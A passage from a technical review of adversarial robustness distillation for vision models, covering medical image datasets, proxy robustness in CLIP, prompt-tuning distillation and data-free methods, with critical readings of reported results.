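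### Colour shortcuts in the tissue data

A more basic problem with CRC100K is that a model can classify many of its images without recognising any tissue. In *NCT-CRC-HE*, Ignatov and Malivenko (2024) reduced each image to its average red, green and blue values and still classified 53.8% of the test images correctly. A colour histogram gave 82.2%, higher than CONCH's zero-shot accuracy in the table above, though on a different test split. Many images of fat and background are also heavily JPEG-compressed, while images of debris and normal tissue are only lightly compressed. Most of the background images are corrupted.

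These shortcuts could also affect robust accuracy. An attack at 8/255 can shift an image's average colour by at most eight steps out of 255, so a classifier that relied on average colour would resist attack when the classes' averages are far enough apart. This might explain some of the undefended ResNet-18's surprising robustness on tissue, but that robustness would not help a doctor who receives slides with a different stain.

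Rodrigues, Serrano and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of standardising stain colour in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset* and found that none completely removed the colour differences between classes. Image distortions also affected one class much more than the others.

This dataset also probably doesn't need a large medical teacher. Ignatov and Malivenko trained an EfficientNet-B0 with about 4 million parameters, pretrained only on ImageNet, that reached 97.7% on clean images. DGHFA's student, with nearly three times as many parameters, reached 95.8%. The two figures may not be comparable, because they come from different test splits. The official test set comes from 50 separate patients, whereas Xiao and colleagues describe a 70/15/15 split. The 100,000 patches come from only 86 slides, so if they split these patches at random,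 patches from the same slide ended up in both the training and test sets.

### MOO-AD on chest X-rays

Dong and colleagues tested MOO-AD, the method with ten varied attacks per image, on three collections of chest X-rays. They measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with a condition than to one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The attack was 20-step PGD at 1/255.

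| Test | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE | MOO-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, clean | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.687 | 0.724 |
| ChestX-ray14, PGD | 0.526 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.561 |
| CheXpert, clean | 0.857 | 0.850 | 0.845 | 0.883 |
| CheXpert, PGD | 0.685 | 0.688 | 0.679 | 0.715 |
| PadChest, clean | 0.602 | 0.619 | 0.615 | 0.632 |
| PadChest, PGD | 0.483 | 0.495 | 0.490 | 0.527 |

MOO-AD has the best score in every row, and its lead under attack is between 0.023 and 0.032. But on ChestX-ray14, an AUC of 0.561 means the attacked model ranks a pair of images correctly only 56% of the time. The full dataset has 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases, according to *Enhancing zero-shot learning in medical imaging* (2025). On PadChest, which includes rare conditions, MOO-AD is barely better than guessing and the other three methods are slightly worse. CheXpert is the only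 dataset on which the model keeps much diagnostic ability under attack, even though the attack radius of 1/255 is the smallest in common use.

The experiment also provides little evidence about compression. The model is a radiology version of CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder and a biomedical text encoder, and Dong and colleagues name no larger teacher or smaller student for it. Its image encoder is as large as CONCH's, so the model is not small.

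The only small diagnostic models in these trials are therefore Xiao and colleagues' two ResNet-18 students. They were tested at a radius eight times larger, but on images from the same collections as their training images, so their accuracy at another hospital is unknown. A reviewer asked why the student was not a smaller network such as MobileNet. Xiao and colleagues replied that they used ResNet-18 for a fair comparison and that their method would also suit MobileNet, but they gave no MobileNet results.

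## Ordinary CLIP as a teacher of adversarial robustness

MMT-ARD paired an ordinary CLIP with a robust one. Two other methods leave out the robust teacher and try to distil adversarial robustness from a CLIP without adversarial training, even though a direct attack at a radius of only 1/255 reduces such a model's accuracy to nearly zero.

The motive is to save compute. Fu and colleagues, whose January 2026 paper gives the first method, argue that training a robust teacher for a large vision-language model takes a prohibitive amount of it. This is true of adversarial training from scratch, but FARE's fine-tuning took only about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP, so the saving is smaller than they suggest.

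### What "proxy robustness" means

Fu and colleagues tested four ordinary CLIP models, with ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 image encoders. They attacked one model with ten-step PGD at 1/255, and the other three still classified most of the resulting images correctly. On several datasets, ViT-B/32 lost no more than 20% of its performance on images made to fool the other models. The two ResNets were less robust.

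They call this property proxy adversarial robustness. It persists at larger radii. When they attacked ViT-B/32 at 4/255 and 8/255, the other CLIP models kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy. Images made to fool CLIP lowered the average accuracy of ALIGN, a separate image-text model, only from 57.9% to 56.1% across seven datasets.

Adversarial images transfer well between conventional classifiers. When Fu and colleagues attacked a small ResNet and a VGG network and tested the images on other architectures, accuracy fell from between 84% and 93% to between 6% and 15%. They conjecture that CLIP models behave differently because training an image encoder and a text encoder together leaves more room for two models to end up different.

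Other evidence on this is mixed. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also describes transfer between large multimodal models as very limited. However, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that adversarial examples transfer well between architectures trained the same way but poorly between models trained differently. If so, they should transfer well from one CLIP model to another.

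Transfer also depends on the attack. PGD optimizes a perturbation to fool one particular model, without optimizing it to fool others. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes perturbations designed to transfer, and these carry over between CLIP models, datasets and tasks. Fu and colleagues therefore observed resistance to ordinary PGD examples made for another model, and an attacker with no access to the model could still succeed more often by using more transferable perturbations.

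### Transferred attacks and direct attacks

An attacker who has the model's own gradients is far more dangerous, and a rough calculation shows why. Let $g$ be the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to the pixels of an image, and $h$ the gradient of the student's. A single-step attack on each model, with radius $\varepsilon$, raises the teacher's loss by about

$$\underbrace{\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|}_{\text{attack on the teacher}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{\varepsilon \sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(h_i)}_{\text{attack on the student}}$$

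If the two gradients agree in sign on 55% of the pixel values, and agreement doesn't depend on the gradient's size, the second sum is only 10% of the first. The teacher then withstands attacks computed on the student, even though its own gradients are no smaller. Proxy robustness therefore comes from the two models being vulnerable in different directions. The student can't usefully inherit it, because an attacker will use the student's own gradients.

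If the teacher still recognises a dog in an image that fools the student, its output on that image, $T(x')$, is a good target. The main risk of using this perturbed target is that the attack may fool the teacher as well. PMG-AFT has this problem early in training because its teacher starts out identical to the student. A teacher with a different architecture should give better targets from the start.

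Fu and colleagues measured this resistance on images made to fool ordinary CLIP models. During distillation, the attacks target a student whose weights keep changing, and the teacher may be less resistant to them.

### How the student learns from the proxy

The teacher in the main experiment is an ordinary ViT-B/16 and the student a ViT-B/32. They are almost the same size, so the experiment tests transfer and not compression. Training takes ten epochs on Tiny ImageNet with two-step PGD at 1/255, and has two phases with different losses:

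$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{warm}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x')\,\|\,T(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{transfer}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x')\,\|\,T(x')\big)$$

The warm-up uses the clean target and a very low learning rate, which keeps the student close to the original CLIP. It also maintains a running average of the weights with a decay factor of 0.9 per epoch, so the original weights still make up 59% of the average after five epochs.

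The second phase starts again from the original CLIP, with the perturbed target and a learning rate 1,000 times as high. Before each later epoch, the method takes an equal average of the student's weights and those saved from the warm-up. This moves the student halfway back towards a model that is still good at zero-shot classification. Fu and colleagues call the full method HPT-GPD, for heterogeneous proxy transfer with generalization-pivot decoupling.

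They support it with a bound on the student's error. For any true distance $d$ between probability vectors, such as total variation, the triangle inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,d\big(S(x'), y\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,d\big(S(x'), T(x)\big) + \mathbb{E}\,d\big(T(x), y\big)$$

and the same holds with $T(x')$ in place of $T(x)$. The first term on the right is what training reduces. The second is the teacher's own error, on clean images in the warm-up and on images made to fool the student in the second phase. Neither requires the teacher to survive a direct attack.

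Fu and colleagues state the bound for cross-entropy and KL divergence and wrongly assert that these obey the triangle inequality. For example, the KL divergence from the two-class distribution $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.1, 0.9)$ is 0.51, but the divergences from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.25, 0.75)$ and from there to $(0.1, 0.9)$ add up to only 0.24. The argument is sound for a true distance, but the method does not minimise one. Even for a true distance, the argument shows only that a student is robust if it matches a good teacher under the worst attack, and gives no reason to expect that training will achieve this.

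### Results under direct attack

The proxy experiments use transferred examples, but the tests of the finished student correctly attack the student itself. The table gives average accuracies in percent over Tiny ImageNet and 15 other datasets, with attacks at 1/255. The AutoAttack column uses two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| ViT-B/32 | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.9 | 17.4 | 1.7 |
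| TeCoA | 47.0 | 27.0 | – |
| PMG-AFT | 55.2 | 30.0 | 5.6 |
| HPT-GPD | 57.8 | 35.2 | 11.4 |

HPT-GPD leads on every measure, and its clean accuracy is only two points below the original's. But its robust accuracy is two-thirds lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. On Tiny ImageNet, its training dataset, accuracy falls from 19.6% to 2.3%. Most of the remaining robustness comes from three datasets of easy, low-resolution images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10). On the other 13, HPT-GPD averages 5.5% and PMG-AFT 0.9%.

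The baseline is also weak. Xing and colleagues measured 33.9% for PMG-AFT under AutoAttack at the same radius after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, six times the figure here. The comparison with TeCoA has a different problem. Most scores for TeCoA and the original CLIP are multiples of 1/512, which suggests that Fu and colleagues tested those two models on only 512 images from many of the datasets.

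The proxy's lead over TeCoA is clearer at larger radii, though only under PGD. Models trained and tested at 4/255 averaged 17.8% robust accuracy with the proxy and 7.9% without it, with clean accuracy of 56.0% and 36.9%, respectively. FARE's ViT-B/32, which has no second model as a teacher, reached 21.9% robust accuracy at that radius under a stronger attack. But it was trained on ImageNet with more attack steps and lost more clean accuracy, so the two methods are hard to rank.

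Fu and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack, which uses the gradients of both the student and the teacher. The student scored 42.5%, compared with 35.2% under ordinary PGD. This shows that the adaptive attack was weaker, although they take it as further evidence of robustness. Only the student classifies the images, so adding the gradients of a teacher that errs in other directions wastes part of the perturbation.

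### How much does the proxy contribute?

Using the transfer loss without the warm-up gave 38.1% accuracy under PGD and 52.3% on clean images. Adding the warm-up lowered PGD accuracy by 2.9 points and raised clean accuracy by 5.4. The run with neither is PMG-AFT, so the ablation never compares the full recipe with and without the ViT-B/16 teacher. The weight averaging could account for a good part of the clean accuracy, since it would pull any student back towards the original CLIP.

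Two controls are more informative. Distilling ViT-B/16 into ViT-B/32 on clean images alone left 11.7% accuracy under PGD, lower than the original CLIP's 17.4%, so an ordinary teacher passes on no robustness by itself. An ensemble of the two ordinary models, with no adversarial training, reached 18.1%, so disagreement between two ordinary models does not protect the ensemble.

Fu and colleagues also tried a robust teacher, a ViT-B/16 adversarially fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. They report that it caused severe overfitting and advise against adversarially fine-tuning the teacher on such a dataset first. The figures below are accuracies under attack.

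| Teacher | Tiny ImageNet | Average of nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 31.3 | 43.2 |
| Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP | 51.9 | 25.6 |

The ordinary teacher was much better for general zero-shot use, but the robust teacher was better by more than 20 points on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. A small student with a fixed list of classes is closer to the Tiny ImageNet case. On the nine other datasets, the robust teacher's student averaged only 30.6% even on clean images, so the loss there may come from the narrow training dataset rather than the teacher's robustness.

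They choose the model with the best clean accuracy as the proxy. This follows almost directly from the observation that started the work. If transferred examples hardly affect a model, its accuracy on them will be close to its clean accuracy, so the most accurate model will look the most robust. The teacher did not have to be another CLIP. A student taught by ALIGN reached 25.2% accuracy under PGD on the seven datasets mentioned above, less than half of ALIGN's own accuracy on transferred examples.

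Only one experiment distills into a smaller model. The teacher is ViT-B/32 and the student is CLIP's ResNet-50, whose image encoder is less than half the size of the teacher's. Fu and colleagues report that the student beat TeCoA on most datasets in both clean and robust accuracy. In the main experiment, a training epoch took 1,486 seconds, which was faster than PMG-AFT (1,817) but slower than TeCoA (1,112).

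### Prompt tuning with a clean teacher

The second method, Adversarial Prompt Distillation (APD), dates from 2024. *TAME* (2026), a paper on tuning prompts at test time, lists it as a 2026 conference paper. APD also learns from an ordinary CLIP but changes much less of the student.

Prompt tuning freezes both of CLIP's encoders and trains a few extra input vectors. Trainable vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ replace the words "a photo of a" in the text prompt, so the vector for class $c$ becomes $w_c = G(v_1, \dots, v_m, \text{name}_c)$. Prompt tuning also adds trainable vectors $u$ to the sequence of patches that the image encoder processes. Sixteen text vectors of 512 numbers each contain 8,192 trainable values in total, compared with about 86 million weights in a ViT-B image encoder.

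Adversarial prompt tuning chooses $u$ and $v$ to lower the loss on attacked images. A clean teacher fits in as an additional KL term. In the simplest version, with the clean target and a weight $\lambda$, the objective is

$$\min_{u,v}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(y, S_{u,v}(x')\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S_{u,v}(x')\big)\Big]$$

APD trains image and text prompts while distilling from a clean pretrained CLIP. It beat earlier adversarial prompt tuning methods in robust and clean accuracy on several datasets. The APD paper concludes that a non-robust teacher can improve both.

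Training both text and image prompts makes sense because the attacker changes only the image. Text prompts can move the class vectors apart, but only image prompts can reduce how far an attack moves the image vector. An improvement over a method that tunes only text prompts could therefore come from the image prompts rather than the teacher. Isolating the teacher's effect requires keeping both sets of prompts and setting $\lambda$ to zero.

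Prompt tuning reduces the number of trained parameters but does not shrink the finished model. The student keeps all of CLIP's weights and processes slightly longer inputs, so APD is evidence about transfer, not compression. Training so few parameters probably also limits how robust any teacher can make the student. MOO-AD's student was little more than half as robust with image prompts alone as it was when the whole image encoder was trained.

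### Why a non-robust teacher can help

Robust training needs attacked images and a target for each one. The training loop generates the attacks, whichever teacher is used. The target only has to describe the image well, so a model that classifies clean images well can supply it, even if that model would fail on the attacked version. FARE already does this, with the original CLIP as its only teacher.

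Using an ordinary classifier to teach robustness predates CLIP. In *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a WideResNet-34-10 by minimising the squared difference between its raw scores on attacked images and an ordinary classifier's raw scores on the clean versions. They argue that the ordinary classifier better captures which classes are similar. An attack can make a robust-trained network confuse a dog with a truck, whereas an ordinary network's uncertainty about a clean photograph of a dog is more likely to involve cats.

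The experiments used two kinds of clean teacher, one trained beforehand and then frozen, and one trained alongside the student. The attack was 20-step PGD at about 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 86.8 | 52.9 | 60.9 | 27.5 |
| Frozen clean teacher | 89.0 | 55.4 | 67.7 | 30.2 |
| Clean teacher trained alongside | 87.1 | 56.6 | 66.3 | 34.3 |

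This comparison isolates the teacher's effect better than either CLIP study does, because the baseline has the same student architecture and training attack. The frozen teacher, an ensemble of two large networks, is the closer parallel to an ordinary CLIP. It added two to three points of robustness and two to seven points of clean accuracy. The teacher trained alongside the student added more robustness than the frozen one, although it was only a ResNet-18, about a quarter of the student's size.

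However, that second teacher differs from an ordinary one because the matching loss updates its weights too. It sees only clean images, but its outputs shift towards something the robust student can reproduce. *D2R* (2025) repeated the comparison with a ResNet-18 as both teacher and student, and also found that the jointly trained teacher made the student more robust than the frozen one did. We can't expect the same benefit from a frozen CLIP, whose outputs don't adapt to the student.

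The gains are also smaller over better baselines and under stronger attacks. When Cui and colleagues added their jointly trained teacher to TRADES, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 26.9% to 29.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 52.6% to 53.1% on CIFAR-10.

With a small student, a clean teacher can even reduce robustness. Goldblum and colleagues distilled ordinary teachers into MobileNetV2 with ARD on CIFAR-10:

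| Teacher | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training) | 80.5 | 46.9 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 84.2 | 44.6 |
| Ordinary WideResNet-34-10 | 84.4 | 42.5 |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 79.5 | 50.2 |

Both ordinary teachers raised clean accuracy by nearly four points and lowered robustness by two to four, and the larger teacher lowered it more. Zi and colleagues found a similar loss of robustness when they gave RSLAD soft labels from a non-robust teacher. Cui and colleagues used a student model with 20 times as many parameters as MobileNetV2. Its size may explain why it could match a clean teacher's confident outputs under attack without losing robustness, but the difference in loss functions may also be a reason.

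The benefit to clean accuracy is therefore much better established than the benefit to robustness. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues' clean-target warm-up raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness, and their clean-only control confirms that attacks are needed during training. APD improved both clean accuracy and robustness, as in Cui and colleagues' results. But neither CLIP study tests a student as small as MobileNetV2, where the evidence from conventional classifiers is least favourable to an ordinary teacher.

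## Distilling robustness without the original training images

All the distillation methods so far have needed real images, usually from ImageNet or the student's own task, but these are sometimes unavailable. *Out of Thin Air* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the systems most in need of robustness, such as face recognition and medical diagnosis, tend to have private training data. Copyright can also prevent a model's owner from sharing its training images, and the largest collections are hard to share. OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not the 400 million captioned images it was trained on.

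For CLIP itself, the missing images matter less than one might expect. CLIP can label any image, so researchers have simply distilled it on ImageNet. The harder case is a task for which the person training the student has no suitable images. Data-free distillation then generates the training images, either with a small generator trained against the teacher or with a large text-to-image model. ("Data-free" is a loose term, because a text-to-image model has itself trained on a great many images.)

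### A generator trained against the teacher

Wang and colleagues start with a generator $g$ that has random weights. It turns random noise $z$ and a randomly chosen class $y$ into a 32-by-32 image $\hat{x} = g(z, y)$. With a robust teacher $T$ and a student $S$, the generator's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gen}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, T(\hat{x})\big) - (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(\hat{x})\,\|\,S^{\tau}(\hat{x})\big)$$

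The first term is small when the teacher assigns the image to class $y$. The second term lowers the loss when the teacher and student disagree, so it steers the generator towards images that the student does not yet classify as the teacher does.

Suppose there are three classes, and the generator is asked for the first. On image A, the teacher outputs $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and the student $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$. On image B, the teacher outputs $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and the student $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$. The teacher's cross-entropy with the intended class is 0.22 on A and 0.51 on B, and the divergence between teacher and student is 0.04 on A and 0.40 on B. With $\lambda = 0.9$, image A has the lower loss (0.20 against 0.42), so the generator learns to make typical images. With $\lambda = 0.2$, image B has the lower loss (−0.22 against 0.01), so the generator learns to make images that expose the student's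 mistakes.

The method sets $\lambda$ automatically from the number of classes $C$ and the teacher's average confidence:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{C \cdot \mathrm{mean\ confidence\ of\ } T}$$

On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ is 0.2 when the teacher's average confidence is 50% and 0.11 when it is 90%. The weight therefore shifts towards disagreement as the images become easier for the teacher.

For every update of the generator, the student gets five. A ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 turns each generated image into $\hat{x}'$, and the student's loss is

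$$\mathcal{L}_{S} = \mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(\hat{x}')\,\|\,S^{\tau}(\hat{x}')\big), \qquad \tau = \max\big\{C \cdot \mathrm{mean}\,|\mathrm{conf}_T - \mathrm{conf}_S|,\; 1\big\}$$

The target is again the perturbed one, without a hard label. Here $\mathrm{conf}_T$ is the teacher's highest class probability and $\mathrm{conf}_S$ is the student's probability for the same class. Early in training the two models differ a lot, so the temperature is high and the targets are soft. On CIFAR-10, an average gap of 0.4 gives $\tau = 4$, and the temperature reaches its minimum of 1 once the gap falls to 0.1.

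### What the missing images cost

The teachers were a WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-70-16 for CIFAR-100. Wang and colleagues compared their method with eight older ones, most of which were designed to pass on ordinary accuracy. For the comparison, they added the same PGD attack to the student's training. The table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for the new method and five of the older ones.

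| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 27.9 | 25.0 | 14.5 | 11.8 |
| ZSKT | 26.7 | 24.4 | 15.5 | 9.2 |
| DFAD | 26.5 | 24.0 | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| DAFL | 22.3 | 18.9 | 17.2 | 15.8 |
| DFQ | 21.6 | 16.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 |
| *Out of Thin Air* | 32.1 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| Teacher | 53.1 | 53.1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

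The new method leads in every column, by one to four points. The older methods rank differently on the two datasets, so none is consistently second.

With the real training images, the same CIFAR-10 teacher brought Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18 to 51.5% robust accuracy with RSLAD and 49.2% with ARD, so removing the images lowers it by 17 to 19 points. Training on real images without a teacher gave 45.8%, so the images helped this student far more than the robust teacher did. Clean accuracy is also poor, at 66.4% for the data-free ResNet-18 compared with 84.9% for the teacher.

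Even these figures may overstate how well data-free training works. For each method, Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint from whichever epoch had the highest accuracy under a PGD attack. Measuring that accuracy presumably required real, labelled images, which someone with no data would not have.

Most of the method's advantage comes from the automatic $\lambda$. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the automatic value gave 30.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 24.2% for the best fixed value tested, 0.3. A fixed value of 0.1 gave 22.5%, and values of 0.5 and above gave about 9%, slightly worse than guessing. However, the automatic $\lambda$ is below 0.3 whenever the teacher's average confidence exceeds a third, so it was probably between 0.1 and 0.3 for most of training. No fixed value in that range was tested, and a constant of 0.2 might have done nearly as well.

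Using the changing temperature in the student's loss as well raised the result from 30.1% to 32.1% on CIFAR-10, but only from 19.0% to 19.2% on CIFAR-100. The gain may be smaller on CIFAR-100 because the temperature formula multiplies the gap by the number of classes. With 100 classes, a gap of 0.4 gives a temperature of 40, which makes the teacher's output almost uniform.

Wang and colleagues also try to prove that data-free robust distillation is harder than other kinds, but the proof fails. They bound the "information" that the student can receive by the teacher's average output, and then bound that output by a quantity that is smaller for robust teachers and for less varied images. But a smaller upper bound doesn't imply a smaller output, and the average output doesn't measure information. If the outputs are probabilities, for instance, their average always sums to one. The 19-point gap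 is much better evidence that the task is hard.

Adding the generator made each training step only about 14% slower than in distillation on real images and raised memory use by 6%.

### Why equal class proportions leave some classes weak

Average robustness can hide classes that have almost none. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FERD*, examined students from five data-free methods and found that they were weakest on the same classes as the teacher, but with larger differences between classes than the teacher had. All five methods had generated equal numbers of images per class, which doesn't produce equal robustness because some classes are harder to defend. Cats and dogs, for example, resemble each other more than either resembles a ship, so a smaller perturbation can make a model mistake one for the other.

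The attacks' success in the tests also varied with the target class. Images of aeroplanes (CIFAR-10's first class) were particularly easy to turn into trucks (its last), while attacks aimed at other classes mostly failed.

FERD generates more images of the weak classes. It attacks the generated images with PGD and measures the teacher's margin on each, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. It then averages the margins for each class, $\bar{m}_c$, and draws new images of class $c$ with probability

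$$p_c = \frac{\exp(-\bar{m}_c)}{\sum_{j}\exp(-\bar{m}_j)}$$

For three classes with average margins of 2, 1 and −0.5, the formula gives 6%, 17% and 77% of the images. The weights were less extreme in practice. In CIFAR-10, the weakest class, cats, received 31% of the images instead of the 10% it would get from an equal split. Because the margins come from the teacher, the formula corrects the student's weaknesses only to the extent that the teacher shares them.

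FERD deals with the uneven attacks in two further steps. While training the generator, it identifies the feature channels in the teacher that are most sensitive to a little noise, and penalises images for which these channels alone favour particular classes. It then attacks the images with an extra term that pulls the teacher's output towards a uniform distribution, so the attacks don't all end in the same wrong class. As printed, this attack uses only the teacher's gradients, so it would find the student's weak points only where the teacher shares them. The student trains with RSLAD's loss.

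The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack, on average and for the weakest class. Fast is a data-free method from 2022, and DFHL comes from a 2024 paper on stealing robust models without their data.

| Method | ResNet-18, average | ResNet-18, worst class | MobileNetV2, average | MobileNetV2, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSKT | 17.2 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 1.6 |
| Fast | 33.2 | 17.6 | 18.4 | 6.9 |
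| DFHL | 36.4 | 18.5 | 32.6 | 13.7 |
| FERD | 39.3 | 19.6 | 38.0 | 20.1 |

The 6.4-point gain for the worst class reported in the abstract is for MobileNetV2. For ResNet-18 the gain is 1.1 points. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the ResNet-18 gain amounts to 11 images and could easily be due to chance. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues averaged the weakest tenth of the classes. FERD raised this average from 1.7% to 4.4% for ResNet-18 and from 0.4% to 1.9% for MobileNetV2, which still leaves these classes practically undefended.

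How much fairer the students are is also debatable. The paper measures unfairness as a normalised standard deviation across classes, which for ResNet-18 fell from 0.369 with DFHL to 0.337 with FERD. If the paper normalises by dividing by the average, the standard deviation itself barely changed, from 13.4 points to 13.3, and the measure fell mainly because the student became more robust overall. For MobileNetV2, the standard deviation fell by about a point.

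The ablation supports reweighting more clearly. Without reweighting, ResNet-18's worst-class accuracy under PGD fell from 38.6% to 34.6%, while average accuracy on clean images rose by 0.6 points. Removing both steps against uneven attacks lowered worst-class accuracy by 2.4 points.

FERD's PGD figures probably overstate its robustness. Its ResNet-18 scores 55.1% under PGD but 39.3% under AutoAttack, a gap of about 16 points, compared with about four for Wang and colleagues' student.

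FERD's 39.3% is hard to compare with the 32.1% of *Out of Thin Air*, because Li and colleagues did not include that method among their baselines and the two papers report different scores for the methods both tested. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ZSKT scores 26.7% in the earlier paper and 17.2% in the later one, while Fast scores 25.4% and 33.2%. These differences are larger than the seven points between the two new methods. FERD also scores below the 45.8% achieved by training on real images without a teacher.

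### Training on text-to-image output

Small generators work on small images. For ImageNet and similar datasets, *PRISM*, a 2025 paper discussed below, reports a clear advantage for diffusion models. These models have already learned what objects look like, so they can generate a detailed picture of a class from its name.

However, such pictures do not fully replace photographs. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) compared models trained only on Stable Diffusion images with similar models trained on real ones. None of the models had adversarial training, and the PGD attack used a radius of 1/255. The last two columns are averages over ten kinds of noise, blur and other corruption.

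| Model | Clean, real | Clean, synthetic | PGD, real | PGD, synthetic | Corrupted, real | Corrupted, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 42.9 | 16.7 | 1.3 | 53.0 | 14.4 |
| ViT-B | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 | 5.1 | 53.6 | 25.4 |
| CLIP | 68.3 | 55.1 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 45.6 | 23.5 |

The synthetic models have lower clean accuracy and also lose a larger share of it under corruption. The ResNet-50 trained on real images keeps 66% of its accuracy, compared with 34% for the one trained on synthetic images. Singh and colleagues suggest that real photographs contain noise and blur, so a model learns to cope with them, whereas generated images are too clean. The ViT-B did badly even though it trained on 16 million generated images, compared with 1.2 million real ones.

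The PGD columns are less informative because an undefended ResNet-50 keeps 16.7% accuracy, which suggests the attack was probably weak. The figures also don't show how well a student would do after adversarial training on generated images. The strongest conventional robust teachers did train on huge numbers of diffusion images, as well as real ones.

Other results were more favourable. The models trained on synthetic images relied more on shape and less on texture than most of those trained on real images, and were about as resistant to misleading backgrounds. SynCLR, a self-supervised model trained on 600 million generated images, reached 80.5% on ImageNet and 49.9% on corrupted images, although its final classification layer was trained on real ImageNet photographs.

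The prompts used to generate the images had a large effect on both accuracy and robustness. With 16 million images, a ViT-B reached 51% accuracy when the prompts were bare class names and 60% when they included a generated caption. Using 80 prompt templates, such as "high-quality photo of" followed by the class name, raised the share of accuracy kept on corrupted images from 42% to 54%. Mixing in real images helped more. A CLIP model trained on 371 million images kept 31% of its accuracy on corrupted images when all the training images were synthetic and 52% when some were real, the same as with only real images.

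### Distilling CLIP through varied prompts

In those experiments, the supervised models learned from the class name in the prompt. A teacher can instead give each generated image a soft label. Chen, Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Vision-Language Foundation Models*, did this with an ordinary CLIP ViT-B/32 as the teacher and a ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 as the student. They aimed for robustness to natural shift and did not test attacks.

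To make an image, they start from a random VQGAN code and adjust it until CLIP's vector for the decoded image is close to its vector for the prompt. CLIP both guides the generator and teaches the student. In DAD, by contrast, the VQGAN images were altered ImageNet photographs, and the one trial of Stable Diffusion used the same prompt for every image.

With the prompt "A dog" every time, the images soon look alike. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of varying them:

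- Mix-Prompt takes style words from a list of 86 and blends the text vectors of two styled prompts for the same class, $w = \lambda w_1 + (1-\lambda) w_2$.
- Random-Prompt inserts a made-up word. Its vector comes from a normal distribution fitted to CLIP's vocabulary, with the standard deviation multiplied by ten.
- Contrastive-Prompt starts from such a made-up word and then adjusts it so that the text vector of the whole prompt moves away from those of earlier prompts.

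They generated 3,000 images per class. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the styles or sources in each benchmark.

| ResNet-18 trained with | PACS | PACS, sketches only | VLCS | ImageCLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt per class | 52.8 | 25.3 | 57.9 | 73.1 |
| Mix-Prompt | 72.7 | 50.1 | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Random-Prompt | 69.0 | 38.2 | 71.5 | 78.6 |
| Contrastive-Prompt | 76.6 | 52.8 | 74.3 | 80.4 |
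| CLIP teacher | 94.2 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 90.1 |

Variety matters most where the test images differ most from ordinary photographs. Accuracy on sketches more than doubled but is still 31 points below the teacher's. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, the student almost matches CLIP, and a ResNet-50 slightly exceeds it. This is partly because CLIP does poorly there, scoring only 56.4% on one of the four collections.

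On VisDA, which has 12 classes, Contrastive-Prompt raised ResNet-18's accuracy on real images from 65.6% to 70.5% but left its accuracy on computer-rendered images at 70%. With real data, Huang and colleagues' plain distillation run reached 88.4% on PACS, ten points above the best data-free ResNet-50. But their student was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on real images in three of PACS's four styles, and its teacher was a larger CLIP model.

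Older data-free methods did much worse than Contrastive-Prompt with CLIP. Using CLIP's ResNet-50 as the teacher, Chen and colleagues measured 68.8% accuracy on PACS for Contrastive-Prompt, 55.1% for DeepInversion, and between 20% and 32% for three others. DeepInversion adjusts images until the statistics they produce inside the teacher match those stored in its batch-normalisation layers. For CLIP, the stored statistics describe web images, which often contain text. Adding this matching constraint to Contrastive-Prompt cut its accuracy to 62.2%. Most CLIP teachers are vision transformers, which have no batch-normalisation layers, so the technique can't be applied to them.

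### Should the images resemble the training set?

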